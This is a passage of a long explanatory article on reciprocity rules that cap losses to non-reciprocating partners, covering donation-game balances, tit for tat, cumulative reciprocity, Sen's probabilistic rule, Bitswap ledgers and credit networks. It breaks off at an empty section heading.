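# Reciprocity rules that limit losses to agents that do not return favours

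## Favours, balances and what it means to limit a loss

Reciprocity means making one's help to others depend on the help they give back. Biologists, economists and game theorists study it because it can sustain cooperation between agents that are unrelated, have no contract and are mainly self-interested. An agent is anything that chooses how to act, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Favours are rarely exchanged at the same instant, so one agent has to help first and may get nothing back. A rule of reciprocity can limit this loss by setting the point at which an agent stops helping. But if the limit is low, the agent will sometimes refuse to do a favour that would have done a lot of good and been returned later.

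### The donation game

In the standard model, a favour is an act in which the giver loses an amount c and the receiver gains a larger amount b. For example, lending a ladder to a neighbour is a small nuisance for the lender, but having it for the afternoon is worth much more to the neighbour. Each favour increases the pair's combined welfare by b − c, which is why favours are worthwhile.

LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call the repeated donation game the most basic model of direct reciprocity, meaning reciprocity between the same two parties. In each round, both players decide whether to help or refuse without knowing the other's choice for that round. The table gives the payoffs to one player, with values for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets.

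| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| Player refuses | b (3) | 0 (0) |

This is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its four payoffs are R, the reward when both help; T, the temptation payoff for taking a favour and refusing one; S, the "sucker's payoff" for helping a partner who refuses; and P, the punishment when both refuse. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and here 3 > 2 > 0 > −1. The repeated version usually also requires 2R > T + S (here, 4 > 2), so that two players do better by helping in every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

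Suppose the two meet only once. If the partner helps, a player gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the partner refuses, the player gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing is better by exactly c in both cases, so two self-interested strangers both refuse and get 0, although each could have had 2 if both had helped. The same happens if they play a fixed number of rounds and both know the number. In the last round, refusing can't affect later rounds, so both refuse. Helping in the round before can't change that, so both refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

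### When returning a favour pays

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a solution in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). An individual can gain by giving something up to help another if the other is likely to help it later. Trivers built a model to show how natural selection can work against cheaters, or non-reciprocators, which accept favours and return none. He applied it to warning cries in birds, to human beings, and to cleaning symbioses, in which a small fish picks parasites off a larger one that could have eaten it.

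How likely does "later" have to be? Say that after each round there is another with probability w, so that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). The partner faces a giver who plays tit for tat, helping in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last. A partner who always helps earns b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. A partner who always refuses earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better plan when

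(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which rearranges to w > c/b.

The chance of meeting again must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. With a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, it must be above one in three. If the cost were 2.7 instead, the chance would have to be above nine in ten.

This condition describes the partner's incentives, so it is reliable only to the extent that the partner acts on them. A partner may be careless, may be about to leave for reasons the giver does not know, or may want something else. Such a partner can take favours and never return them, even where w is 0.99. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025), which also uses the repeated donation game, still lists exploitation by aggressive defectors as one of two major challenges for the evolution of cooperation. The other is overly permissive cooperators, who fail to resist defectors and so allow them to spread.

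A permissive rule can reciprocate favours and still allow unlimited losses. LaPorte and colleagues study memory-one strategies, which respond only to what happened in the previous round. One of these, generous tit for tat, always returns a favour and answers a refusal with a favour some fixed fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds in the running example, a non-reciprocator collects a favour in about two rounds out of three for as long as the relationship lasts. After 300 rounds the giver is down by about 200. The loss has no ceiling because the strategy keeps no tally of favours given and received.

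### Two balances and a proof

A running balance is a record of what the giver has given one partner against what it has received from that partner. It comes in two forms.

- The count balance is the number of favours given minus the number received.
- The value balance is the costs the giver has borne minus the benefits it has received, all in the giver's own units. Turn its sign round and it is the giver's net gain from knowing the partner.

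If the giver has done G favours and received F, the count balance is G − F and the value balance is cG − bF. In the donation game, the totals G and F are enough to work out both players' overall payoffs. LaPorte and colleagues point out that the game satisfies "equal gains from switching", R + P = T + S, where both sides equal b − c. When this holds, the players' overall payoffs depend only on how often each of them helps, not on when.

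A limit turns the record into a rule: the giver helps only if the balance after helping would be at most k for a count balance, or at most L for a value balance. Such rules appear in the literature under other names. The simulations in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) include a strategy called cumulative reciprocity, in which a player refuses only if the partner's refusals outnumber its own by more than a fixed margin Δ. This is a count balance, because both players act in every round and so the partner's surplus of refusals equals the player's surplus of favours. A player whose surplus is exactly Δ still helps, so the limit k is Δ + 1.

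The value balance comes with a guarantee that takes only a few lines to prove. Write V for the balance. It starts at 0, and at every moment it equals the giver's loss since the start, that is, how much worse off the giver is than if it had never dealt with the partner. Two kinds of event change V:

1. The partner does a favour. V falls.
2. The giver does a favour. V rises by c, and the rule permits this only if the result is at most L.

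So V can never get above L, after one round or after a million.

The argument does not depend on the partner's motives, intelligence or memory, or on the order of the favours. The bound therefore holds for every partner, including an adversarial one, which the giver assumes will choose whatever behaviour harms the giver most. It also holds when both move at the same time, because the giver checks the limit as if the partner were about to refuse, and a favour that arrives in the same round only lowers V. Costs can differ between favours, provided the giver uses the cost of the favour it is deciding on. The bound still holds if the giver discounts later rounds, because the value it places on the whole relationship is then a weighted average of its running totals, none of which is below −L.

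For the count balance, the same reasoning shows that G never exceeds F + k. The giver's loss is therefore at most c(F + k) − bF, or ck − (b − c)F. This bound is never more than ck, and it shrinks with every favour the partner returns. It is the stronger result in the donation game, but it assumes that each returned favour is worth b. If the partner answers every favour that cost the giver 1 with a favour worth 0.1, the count stays level while the giver loses 0.9 per exchange for ever. A value balance would record the returned favour at 0.1, and the giver would soon stop. Keeping a value balance takes more than counting, because the giver has to know what each favour it gave cost it and what each favour it received was worth to it. It does not need the partner to report either figure, though false reports matter a great deal once a rule depends on what the partner says about its own costs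 and needs.

The limit also has to be large enough to allow a first favour. A giver whose L is smaller than c, or whose k is zero, never helps first, so two such givers can wait for each other indefinitely.

### A partner who stops

With b = 3 and c = 1 again, and both limits set at 2, a non-reciprocator gets the same treatment under either balance. The giver helps twice, losing 2 in total, and then refuses because a third favour would raise the balance to 3.

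With a partner who starts well, the giver stops helping at different times depending on which balance it limits. Suppose the two help each other for ten rounds, after which the partner keeps accepting favours but never returns another. After the ten rounds, the giver has received 30 and spent 10, a net gain of 20. Its count balance is 0, so if it limits that balance to 2, it does two more favours and stops. Its value balance is −20, so if it limits that balance to 2 instead, it does 22 more favours before stopping.

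| | Value balance, L = 2 | Count balance, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the partner takes after stopping | 22 | 2 |
| Giver's final position | −2 | +18 |
| Giver's fall from its best position (+20) | 22 | 2 |
| Partner's final position | +86 | +26 |

The value balance has limited the loss as guaranteed, leaving the giver only 2 worse off than if the two had never met. But the giver kept giving to a partner who had visibly stopped cooperating, and so lost everything it had gained in ten good rounds. The proof limits the loss since the start, but not the loss from the peak, which is how far the giver has fallen from the best position it had reached with the partner. Under a value balance, a partner can use up the giver's past gains by taking favours without returning them, so a patient exploiter would want to build up those gains first.

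This is only partly a defect. Each of the 20 extra favours took 1 from the giver and gave 3 to the partner, so the two players together end up with 84 under the value balance and 44 under the count balance. If the partner had stopped because it fell ill, and meant to resume in the fifteenth round after that, the giver would have kept helping it throughout under the value balance but stopped after two favours under the count balance. The record does not show whether the partner is ill or exploiting the giver, so the giver can only decide how much it is prepared to lose on the chance that the partner will resume.

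The count balance also does not strictly cap the loss from the peak. If the partner had done its ten favours first, the giver would have risen to +30 with a count balance of −10. It would then owe ten favours but be willing to do twelve, and would finish at +18 as before, but 12 below its peak. A giver can strictly cap this fall by resetting its value balance to zero whenever it reaches a new best position. The same proof then holds, with "since the peak" in place of "since the start". But a generous partner that did ten favours up front would get only two in return before being refused, and would be right to think the giver was close to a non-reciprocator.

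### Three kinds of guarantee

"Limiting the loss" can mean different things, and people often quote results about one meaning as if they were about another. The value balance caps the total loss at a fixed amount, however long the relationship lasts.

Much of the theory of repeated games offers only a weaker guarantee, that the average loss per round goes to zero. LaPorte and colleagues compute a player's payoff in the infinitely repeated game from the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes. By that measure, a giver who does a thousand unreturned favours and then stops for good scores zero, the same as a giver who never helped. The total loss can even grow without limit while the average goes to zero. A giver who helps a non-reciprocator in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost 100 after ten thousand rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million rounds (0.001 per round). A guarantee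 about the average therefore gives little protection to an agent with limited resources.

One can also compare the giver's payoff with its partner's. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, use the word "rival" for a strategy that never lets the co-player become better off. In the donation game the partner's lead over the giver is (b + c)(G − F), so a count balance caps the lead at (b + c)k. That is 8 in the example, the gap between +26 and +18. With k = 0 the giver is a rival. The value balance does not cap the lead, and it left the partner 88 ahead. If the giver cares only about its own position, the partner's 86 does it no harm and is arguably good, but in a contest where success is relative, the partner's lead can be fatal. Murase and Baek note that rivals do well in head-to-head matches, while generous strategies that achieve mutual cooperation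 do well in large populations.

Their exhaustive search also found strategies that belong to both classes. This is consistent with the deadlock between two givers with k = 0, because the two results measure losses differently. Whoever helps first is behind until the partner returns the favour, and may stay one favour behind forever. That one favour vanishes in a long-run average but still counts in a total, so under a count of totals one agent has to accept being behind for a while. A limit above zero sets how far behind it can be.

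Three proposals build on this model. The first keeps a running balance with a fixed limit for each partner, the second accepts credit that a partner has earned by helping someone else, and the third sets each partner's limit according to that partner's conduct. They differ in how many useful favours the giver refuses, and in how well they protect the giver when partners change their names, misstate their costs or needs, or act on unknown values acquired in training.

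## The case for a running balance with a fixed limit

A running balance with a fixed limit is attractive mainly because it is simple. The giver needs only its own record of dealings with each partner. The limit caps the loss, so the remaining question is whether it also hinders exchange with partners who would have returned the favours. Much of the evidence comes from tit for tat, which is a form of running balance.

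### Tit for tat

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People sent in programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that helped at random half the time. Axelrod set the payoffs at T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and many later studies use the same numbers. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63.

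Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any match. A round is exploited if the tit-for-tat player helps and the partner refuses. After an exploited round, the player refuses until the partner helps. In the round when the partner does help, the player is still refusing, so that round exactly cancels the exploited one. The player can't be exploited again until this happens. Exploited and cancelling rounds therefore alternate, starting with an exploited one, so the player is always either level or one round behind. With Axelrod's payoffs, one round behind is 5 points, however long the match lasts.

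This makes tit for tat a count balance with a limit of k = 1, although the player never counts anything. The balance is 0 at the start of the game or after the partner does a favour, and 1 after the partner refuses. The partner's last move therefore gives the same information as the full tally, as long as nobody makes a mistake.

Tit for tat won because it and its partners did well together. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat averaged 2.88 points per round, compared with 3 for unbroken mutual help, and came first in about 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate version of tit for tat that checks every 25 turns whether the partner seems random or mostly uncooperative, came first in about 31%.

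Its ranking depended on the other entrants, however. Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament that added 209 other strategies, and the best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. When they gave each move in the original tournament a 1% chance of being the opposite of the one intended, Borufsen's program finished tenth and tit for tat finished below it. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tried 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all settings. So the tournaments are weak evidence that tit for tat is the best rule. But the limit of one exploited round follows from the rule itself, so it holds against any program.

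### Which games have the limit

The donation game allows only two actions, but real favours come in many sizes. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, determine which symmetric two-player games the result extends to. They define a rule as "essentially unbeatable" if the partner's total lead, over any number of rounds, never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round, even if the partner is infinitely patient and knows in advance everything the tit-for-tat player will do. They prove that tit for tat is essentially unbeatable in such a game if and only if the game is an exact potential game.

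In an exact potential game, one function of the two players' actions tracks everyone's incentives: when either player changes its action alone, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For symmetric games this amounts to something simpler. Each action x has a fixed score f(x), and a player's lead in any round is its own score minus the other player's. The proof that tit for tat is unbeatable then takes one line. If the partner plays x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and the tit-for-tat player starts with y₁, the partner's total lead is

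[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₁).

The tit-for-tat player always repeats the partner's previous action, so the gains and losses in the middle rounds cancel. The remaining lead could have arisen in one round.

Every symmetric game with two actions per player is an exact potential game, including the donation game. A version with favours of different sizes is also an exact potential game if the cost of giving a favour of each size, and the benefit of receiving it, are the same for both players. In that version, a tit-for-tat player who matches the size of the other player's last favour never falls behind by more than the cost plus the benefit of one favour of the largest size. Duersch and colleagues list other examples from economics, including public goods games and competition between two firms facing linear demand.

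Rock-paper-scissors is not an exact potential game. A partner who knows that the other player will copy its last move can cycle through rock, paper and scissors and win every round after the first. Favours could produce a similar cycle if what counts as a good return depended on what the other side was doing at the time. A related rule is to copy the partner only if the partner did better in the last round. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) showed in *Unbeatable imitation* that a partner can exploit this rule without limit only in games of the rock-paper-scissors type.

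More sophisticated players can do worse. If a player forms a belief about what its partner will do and plays the best response, the partner can exploit it by repeating the action that suits the partner. The player eventually gives way, and Duersch and colleagues point out that in some games it then earns less than its partner in every round from then on.

But being unbeatable is not much of an achievement on its own, because the rules that Duersch and colleagues prove unbeatable include never helping at all. Tit for tat is unbeatable and still willing to help anyone who helps back.

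### Equal payoffs on average

William Press and Freeman Dyson arrived at tit for tat by a different method. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes what it calls zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player can ensure that its average exceeds the mutual-refusal payoff of 1 by three times as much as its partner's does. A partner that adjusts its play to earn as much as it can ends up always helping, and it then averages about 1.91 while the extortioner averages about 3.73.

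If the factor is one instead of three, one of the resulting strategies is tit for tat, which forces the two averages to be equal. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) connected this with the earlier theorem by proving that tit for tat is a zero-determinant strategy in exactly the symmetric games where it is unbeatable. Press and Dyson also showed that a longer memory gives a partner no advantage against a player who remembers only one round.

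Equal payoffs can still be low. When a tit-for-tat player meets the extortioner, tit-for-tat requires their surpluses to be equal, while the extortioner's strategy requires one to be three times the other, so both surpluses must be zero. The two players end up refusing each other permanently and earning 1 each per round. The tit-for-tat player avoids extortion but gives up the extra 0.91 per round it could have earned by submitting.

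### Counting more than the last move

If neither player makes mistakes, remembering only the other player's last move works as well as keeping a tally, but a single mistake changes this. Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit for tat and Alice refuses once by accident. Bob refuses in the next round, Alice copies his refusal in the round after, and they keep taking turns refusing. Each move copies the other player's previous move, with a small chance of being flipped by mistake, so in the long run a move is equally likely to be a favour or a refusal. Even very rare mistakes therefore halve the help between two players who both wanted to cooperate.

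Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, proposed a count balance that covers all past rounds. Under their rule, cumulative reciprocity (CURE), Alice refuses only if Bob's refusals so far outnumber hers by more than a tolerance Δ. If Δ is zero and nobody makes a mistake, CURE is the same as tit for tat. The table shows what happens after one accidental refusal in round 2.

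| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat: Alice | help | refuse (mistake) | help | refuse | help |
| Tit for tat: Bob | help | help | refuse | help | refuse |
| CURE, Δ = 0: Alice | help | refuse (mistake) | help | help | help |
| CURE, Δ = 0: Bob | help | help | refuse | help | help |
| CURE, Δ = 1: Alice | help | refuse (mistake) | help | help | help |
| CURE, Δ = 1: Bob | help | help | help | help | help |

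With a tolerance of zero, Bob refuses once and the refusals end there, because Alice counts his refusal against the one she already owes. A tit-for-tat player cannot tell a repayment from a new offence. With a tolerance of one, Bob doesn't respond and remains one favour short.

Let d be the number of Bob's refusals minus the number of Alice's. If no mistakes occur, d never exceeds the limit k, which is Δ + 1. Li and colleagues write that Alice helps a constant defector only in the first Δ rounds, but she also helps when d equals Δ, so she helps in Δ + 1 rounds.

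As in the donation game, Bob's payoff lead is proportional to d, but each step is now worth T − S, so the lead can never exceed

(Δ + 1)(T − S).

With a tolerance of 2 and Axelrod's payoffs, the gap is 3 × 5 = 15 points. Alice's own loss is much smaller, because most of the gap is Bob's gain. Compared with a pair who always refuse and earn 1 point each per round, she loses 1 point in each exploited round, so her total loss to a constant defector is 3 points.

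A fixed gap disappears in a long-run average, so both players earn the same per round in an endless game. Li and colleagues use this to show that a self-interested partner has no reason to exploit the rule. Suppose Bob could average more than R, the payoff from mutual help, against Alice. Her average would equal his, so together they would average more than 2R, which no pair can do. When nobody makes mistakes, Bob can therefore do no better in the long run than to help every time. A self-interested partner who understands the rule would leave most of the tolerance unused, except perhaps near the end of the relationship.

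### What mistakes do to the cap

Li and colleagues model mistakes by giving each player a probability ε of doing the opposite of what it intended. When two players both use CURE with the same tolerance of at least 1, the share of rounds in which each of them helps is

1 − ε × [2 − 3ε + 2Δ(1 − 2ε)] / [1 − 2ε² + 2Δ(1 − 2ε)].

With 1% mistakes and a tolerance of 1, this rate is 98.7%. Two players who always meant to help would reach 99%, so the limit itself prevents about three favours in a thousand. With 10% mistakes, the rates are 87.2% and 90%, and raising the tolerance to 2 lifts the first to 88.3%. This is the best evidence that a low limit can be nearly harmless between willing partners, at least when both have something to offer in every round.

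Against a constant defector, both players intend to refuse in every round once d is above the tolerance. If Alice helps by mistake, d goes up by one, and if Bob helps by mistake, it goes down by one. The two mistakes are equally likely, so d drifts at random. Alice can't bring it back down, because she is already refusing and has no stronger response. If d drifts down to the tolerance, Alice starts helping again and Bob's refusals soon push it back up. Because this drift has a lower limit but no upper limit, d typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

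With a 1% error rate, d averages about 11 above its floor after 10,000 rounds and about 112 after a million. Under Axelrod's payoffs, Bob's lead is then roughly 56 and 560 points respectively, plus the few points that the tolerance allows. His lead per round falls from about 0.006 to 0.0006 points, which is why Li and colleagues can prove that the average payoffs are equal whatever the error rate. However, his total lead no longer has a fixed limit.

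How much this matters depends on whether the giver cares about the gap between the two players' payoffs or only about its own payoff. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each player does about 100 accidental favours in 10,000 rounds. Alice gains 3 from each of Bob's and loses 1 on each of hers, so she finishes with a net gain of nearly 190, although Bob gains more.

A partner who never makes mistakes is more dangerous, because Alice still helps him by accident about once every hundred rounds and he never helps her. She loses 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million, so even their average payoffs differ. The theorem of equal payoffs doesn't apply here because it assumes that both players err at the same rate. A limit caps only the favours that a giver decides to do, since no decision rule can cap accidental ones.

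### Populations and people

A giver with a fixed limit profits only if it meets partners who return favours, so it matters whether such rules can become common. Li and colleagues simulated large populations in which strategies that earn more become more frequent. They introduced CURE, with a tolerance of 1, at a frequency of one in a thousand into nine populations, each using a different strategy. CURE spread through six of them, including populations of constant defectors, extortioners, tit for tat, and generous tit for tat, which recovers from mistakes by granting unearned favours.

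The strategy win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. With a 1% mistake rate, CURE had to start with about 49% of the population to spread against it. CURE did not spread in the two remaining populations, where nearly everyone already helped almost unconditionally, because a player who always helps there earns slightly more than one who occasionally responds to an accidental refusal by refusing in return.

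Li and colleagues then let CURE compete with 14,641 strategies that respond only to the previous round. CURE came to dominate under Axelrod's payoffs. When they varied R, the reward for mutual help, it dominated as long as R was below about 3.6. Just above that, generous versions of tit for tat dominated over a narrow range, and win-stay lose-shift dominated at higher values. Keeping a tally therefore helps most where the reward for cooperation is modest, which is also where a giver is least able to absorb unreturned favours. The competition was somewhat lopsided, because CURE's rivals remembered only one round. In other simulations, Li and colleagues included some strategies that remember two or three rounds, and they report that CURE held up.

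The rule can also fail with a cooperative partner. When a CURE player meets a win-stay lose-shift player and both sometimes make mistakes, the four possible outcomes occur equally often, so both players help in only a quarter of rounds. Each strategy sustains cooperation with its own kind, but the two respond to refusals in incompatible ways.

Li and colleagues also tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 172 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 25 pence. For half of the pairs, the software introduced mistakes by reversing 10% of decisions, and players did not know whether a partner's refusal was deliberate. People helped in 73.3% of rounds in the pairs without mistakes and 62.7% in the pairs with them. The researchers then compared each person's 20 decisions with the predictions of eight strategies. All eight predicted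 decisions equally well in the pairs without mistakes, but in the pairs with them, only CURE, with a tolerance of 3, matched a substantial number of people in every round.

This is suggestive, but the screen showed in each round how often each player had helped so far. People who had to keep count themselves might rely on the tally less. The eight strategies also didn't include unconditional helping, which is hard to tell apart from CURE with a tolerance of 3 when the partner mostly helps.

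### Soft limits

The games so far give both players the same choice in every round. Sen, in *Reciprocity*, a 1996 conference paper on self-interested software agents, objected that real favours are one-sided and vary in size. In his example, someone spends five minutes collecting a friend's photographs and then asks the friend for a lift to the airport that will take two hours. A friend who plays tit for tat has to agree, because the other person granted the last request. A value balance deals with this case, since the friend would compare the time the lift would take with the value of the earlier favour. Sen kept such a balance but replaced the fixed limit with a probability.

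In his rule, an agent records B, the savings it has had from a partner minus the costs it has borne for that partner. This is the value balance with its sign reversed. Asked for a favour that costs C, the agent agrees with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(C − βA − B)/τ]),

where A is the average cost of the agent's tasks. The constant β sets how willing the agent is to help a stranger, and τ sets how gradually its willingness declines. In his experiments Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75. The curve is a sigmoid, a smooth S-shape that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either. Sen wanted the randomness partly because agents who help only those who have already helped them would never begin. A fixed limit above zero also solves that problem, and it does so without turning anyone away at random.

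Because the probability never reaches zero, this rule has no cap, and a non-reciprocator who keeps asking will eventually get another favour. If each favour costs 1 and the average cost is 1, then after n unreturned favours B is −n, and the next favour takes 1 + exp[(n + 0.5)/0.75] requests on average.

| Free favour | Chance per request | Average requests for this favour | Average requests in total |
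|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 12% | 8 | 11 |
| 3rd | 3.4% | 29 | 40 |
| 4th | 0.9% | 107 | 148 |
| 5th | 0.25% | 404 | about 550 |
| 10th | 0.0003% | 317,000 | about 430,000 |

Each further favour takes nearly four times as many requests as the one before, and sixteen would take more than a billion. The total a selfish agent can extract has no strict upper bound, but Sen's analysis treats it as finite, which is close enough for most purposes. Against a partner who can ask only a few hundred times, the soft rule works like a limit of about five favours, while a program that can send millions of requests gets about ten.

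The soft rule's bigger drawback is that it turns down about two-thirds of first requests, including those from partners who would have returned the favour, whereas a giver with a fixed limit of 2 grants them all. Like any value balance, the soft rule also lets a partner draw on credit from earlier favours.

An agent can have both features by using Sen's probability below a fixed limit and refusing every request above it. A limit of 5 changes nothing until a partner has made hundreds of unreturned requests, and from then on it caps the loss.

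A much looser version of the soft rule appears in the original design of Bitswap, the part of the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) that computers use to fetch pieces of files from one another. Each computer keeps a ledger for every peer and calculates a debt ratio, the data it has sent to the peer divided by the data it has received from that peer. According to *Bitswap*, a set of course notes by davidjosearaujo, the chance of sending more drops quickly once the ratio passes two.

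Unlike a limit on the difference between what a peer takes and what it returns, a limit on the ratio does not cap the count balance. A peer that has supplied 10 gigabytes can take about 20 before it meets much resistance, leaving the sender 10 behind, while one that has supplied 1,000 can leave the sender 1,000 behind. A peer that always returns a little more than half of what it takes can continue forever. The sender may still profit, because a peer that takes two units for every one it returns leaves the sender no worse off as long as the sender gains at least twice as much from receiving a unit as it loses by sending one. File-sharing often meets that condition, since a computer with spare bandwidth gives up little by sending.

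A more basic weakness of the ledgers is that a debtor can clear its debt by presenting a false one. When two computers connect, they compare ledgers, and if the entries don't match exactly, both start again from zero.

Bitswap is still in use. Version 0.38.0 of IPFS's software library *Boxo* (2026), released in April 2026, includes it. That doesn't mean that computers on the network ration data by debt, and there is some reason to doubt that they ever did so widely. Grisham (2021), who built and tested several exchange strategies for Bitswap, described this work as the first step in implementing and analysing them. Bitswap is therefore better evidence that engineers find the idea natural than that it works at scale.

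### Many partners at once

Sen tested his rule on a problem in which agents deliver packages from a central depot. Each destination lies on one of four roads, up to three units from the depot, and agents can move between roads only through the depot. An agent about to set out can ask another agent taking the same road to carry its package. It asks only if this would save it more work than it would add for the helper, so every favour in the experiment reduces the group's total work.

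Sen compared four types of agent. Philanthropic agents always agree to help, individual agents neither ask nor help, selfish agents ask but never help, and reciprocative agents follow the probability rule. In groups of a single type, with 100 agents and up to 500 deliveries each, the philanthropic agents travelled about a third less than the individual agents. The reciprocative agents did almost as well. After enough dealings, they had built up balances that led them to help each other nearly every time.

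Sen also ran tit-for-tat agents, which keep helping a partner until that partner refuses to help them. Their average costs were less than 5% below those of the reciprocative agents, but the work was spread much less evenly. Some agents did far more than their share because tit-for-tat agents don't track how much help they have already given. Sen expected tit for tat to do worse if each favour earned exactly one in return, which suggests that a very tight limit can worsen results when favours arise unpredictably.

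Sen then mixed selfish agents into groups of reciprocative ones. With 500 deliveries each, the selfish agents did better than agents who worked alone, but worse than the reciprocative agents, who had learned to refuse them. The reciprocative agents did noticeably worse than a purely philanthropic group, because each had to help selfish agents before it could identify them. In another run, 25 of the 100 agents were selfish and he varied the number of deliveries. The reciprocative agents finished clearly ahead when there were many deliveries, but the selfish agents won when there were few.

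The reversal comes from counting each partner separately. A selfish agent in that group can approach 75 reciprocative agents, and it starts with a clean record with each of them. If there are only a few deliveries to make, it can get help with most of them before its reputation with any one agent suffers. A fixed limit has the same weakness. An agent that allows each of 99 partners two unreturned favours can lose 198 in total, and a selfish agent can likewise collect from all of its partners.

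Sen attributed the selfish agents' success to reciprocative agents not sharing their balances with one another. He suggested that if reciprocative agents broadcast the names of agents that kept refusing to help, selfish agents could no longer exploit them one after another. He did not test this idea, noting that it would require more cooperation among the reciprocative agents.

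## The case for credit that can be passed on to others

Agents that keep a separate balance for each partner can miss out on gains even when everyone returns favours. Suppose Alice can help only Bob, Bob can help only Carol, and Carol can help only Alice. With b = 3 and c = 1, each of them gains 2 whenever favours go once round the ring, so a hundred rounds would bring them 600 in total. But if each keeps a count balance with a limit of 2, all three stop helping after two rounds, because none of them has received a favour from the agent they help. Their total gain stays at 12. With a limit of 10, they would stop after ten rounds.

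All three agents have received exactly as many favours as they have given, but the balances between pairs don't show this. The agents lack what economists call a double coincidence of wants, where each party needs what the other can offer. In a group of hundreds, an agent that helps another seldom needs that same agent's help next. The remedy is to let agents spend credit earned from one partner on help from another.

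### How a favour moves credit

In a credit network, each agent issues its own IOUs and limits how many it will hold from each neighbour. Here, each IOU is a promise of one favour. Agents who are not neighbours can deal with each other through a chain of neighbours.

Take a chain in which Alice and Bob accept up to 5 IOUs from each other, and so do Bob and Carol. Alice and Carol are strangers. Carol needs three favours that only Alice can do:

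1. Carol gives Bob three of her IOUs.
2. Bob gives Alice three of his.
3. Alice does the three favours for Carol.

Later, Carol does four favours for Alice. Alice pays by returning Bob's three IOUs to him and adding one of her own, and Bob pays Carol in the same way. The table shows how many more favours' worth of payment each agent would accept from its neighbour.

| | Alice from Bob | Bob from Alice | Bob from Carol | Carol from Bob |
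|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After Alice's 3 favours for Carol | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| After Carol's 4 favours for Alice | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The 8s appear because Bob would accept his own three IOUs back from Alice plus five of hers, and Carol would do the same with Bob. The two figures for a pair always add up to 10, so payments move credit without creating or destroying it. Each link is still a count balance with a limit of 5, but a favour for a stranger can now change that balance.

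This also lets help continue around the ring, provided all three are neighbours. Alice helps Bob and gets his IOU, and Bob helps Carol and gets hers. When Carol helps Alice, Alice pays by returning Bob's IOU to Bob, who returns Carol's IOU to Carol. Nobody then owes anything, so the cycle can repeat forever with limits of 1.

Larger networks usually offer several routes for a payment. Dandekar, Goel and colleagues (2010), in *Liquidity in Credit Networks*, prove that the choice of route does not affect which later payments succeed. Agents can therefore use any route that works, without planning ahead.

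### What a dishonest group can take

The loss has a limit here too, and the proof resembles the one for a single balance. Divide the names in the network into dishonest ones, which non-reciprocators control, and honest ones. Count the dishonest IOUs that honest agents hold, and subtract the honest IOUs that dishonest names hold. When an honest agent does a favour for a dishonest name, the payment crosses from the dishonest side to the honest side and the count rises by one. A favour in the other direction lowers it by one. A favour between two names on the same side leaves it unchanged, because any payment that crosses over has to cross back. The count therefore equals the favours that the dishonest group has taken minus those it has returned, and

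favours taken − favours returned ≤ the sum of the limits that honest agents have set for dishonest names.

This bound does not depend on how many names an attacker uses. An attacker can invent a thousand names and let them extend one another unlimited credit. If only two honest agents have accepted any of those names as neighbours, with limits of 5 and 3, the whole group can take at most 8 favours. An agent that opens a credit line for every stranger who asks is not protected, so the protection depends on how well honest agents choose their neighbours.

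The agents who made a bad choice bear the loss. If Carol disappears after taking Alice's three favours, Alice still has three IOUs from Bob, but Bob's three IOUs from Carol are now worthless. Bob does three favours for Alice at a cost of 3 and gets nothing in return. Dandekar and colleagues call this fair because it protects each agent from the poor judgement of others.

Bob might disagree, because he gained nothing when Alice helped Carol, and in this model he earns no fee for acting as their intermediary. Dandekar and colleagues leave open whether self-interested agents would agree to pass payments along. They add that charging fees would invalidate the relation on which their proofs depend. This is the weakest point in the case for credit networks, since a rule meant for self-interested agents relies on some of them taking risks for others without reward.

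In return, each agent can extend credit to far fewer others. An agent that extends a limit of 2 to ten neighbours can lose at most 20 favours, compared with 198 if it extends that limit to all 99 partners. It can still deal with the other 89 whenever a path to them has spare credit.

### How often credit runs out

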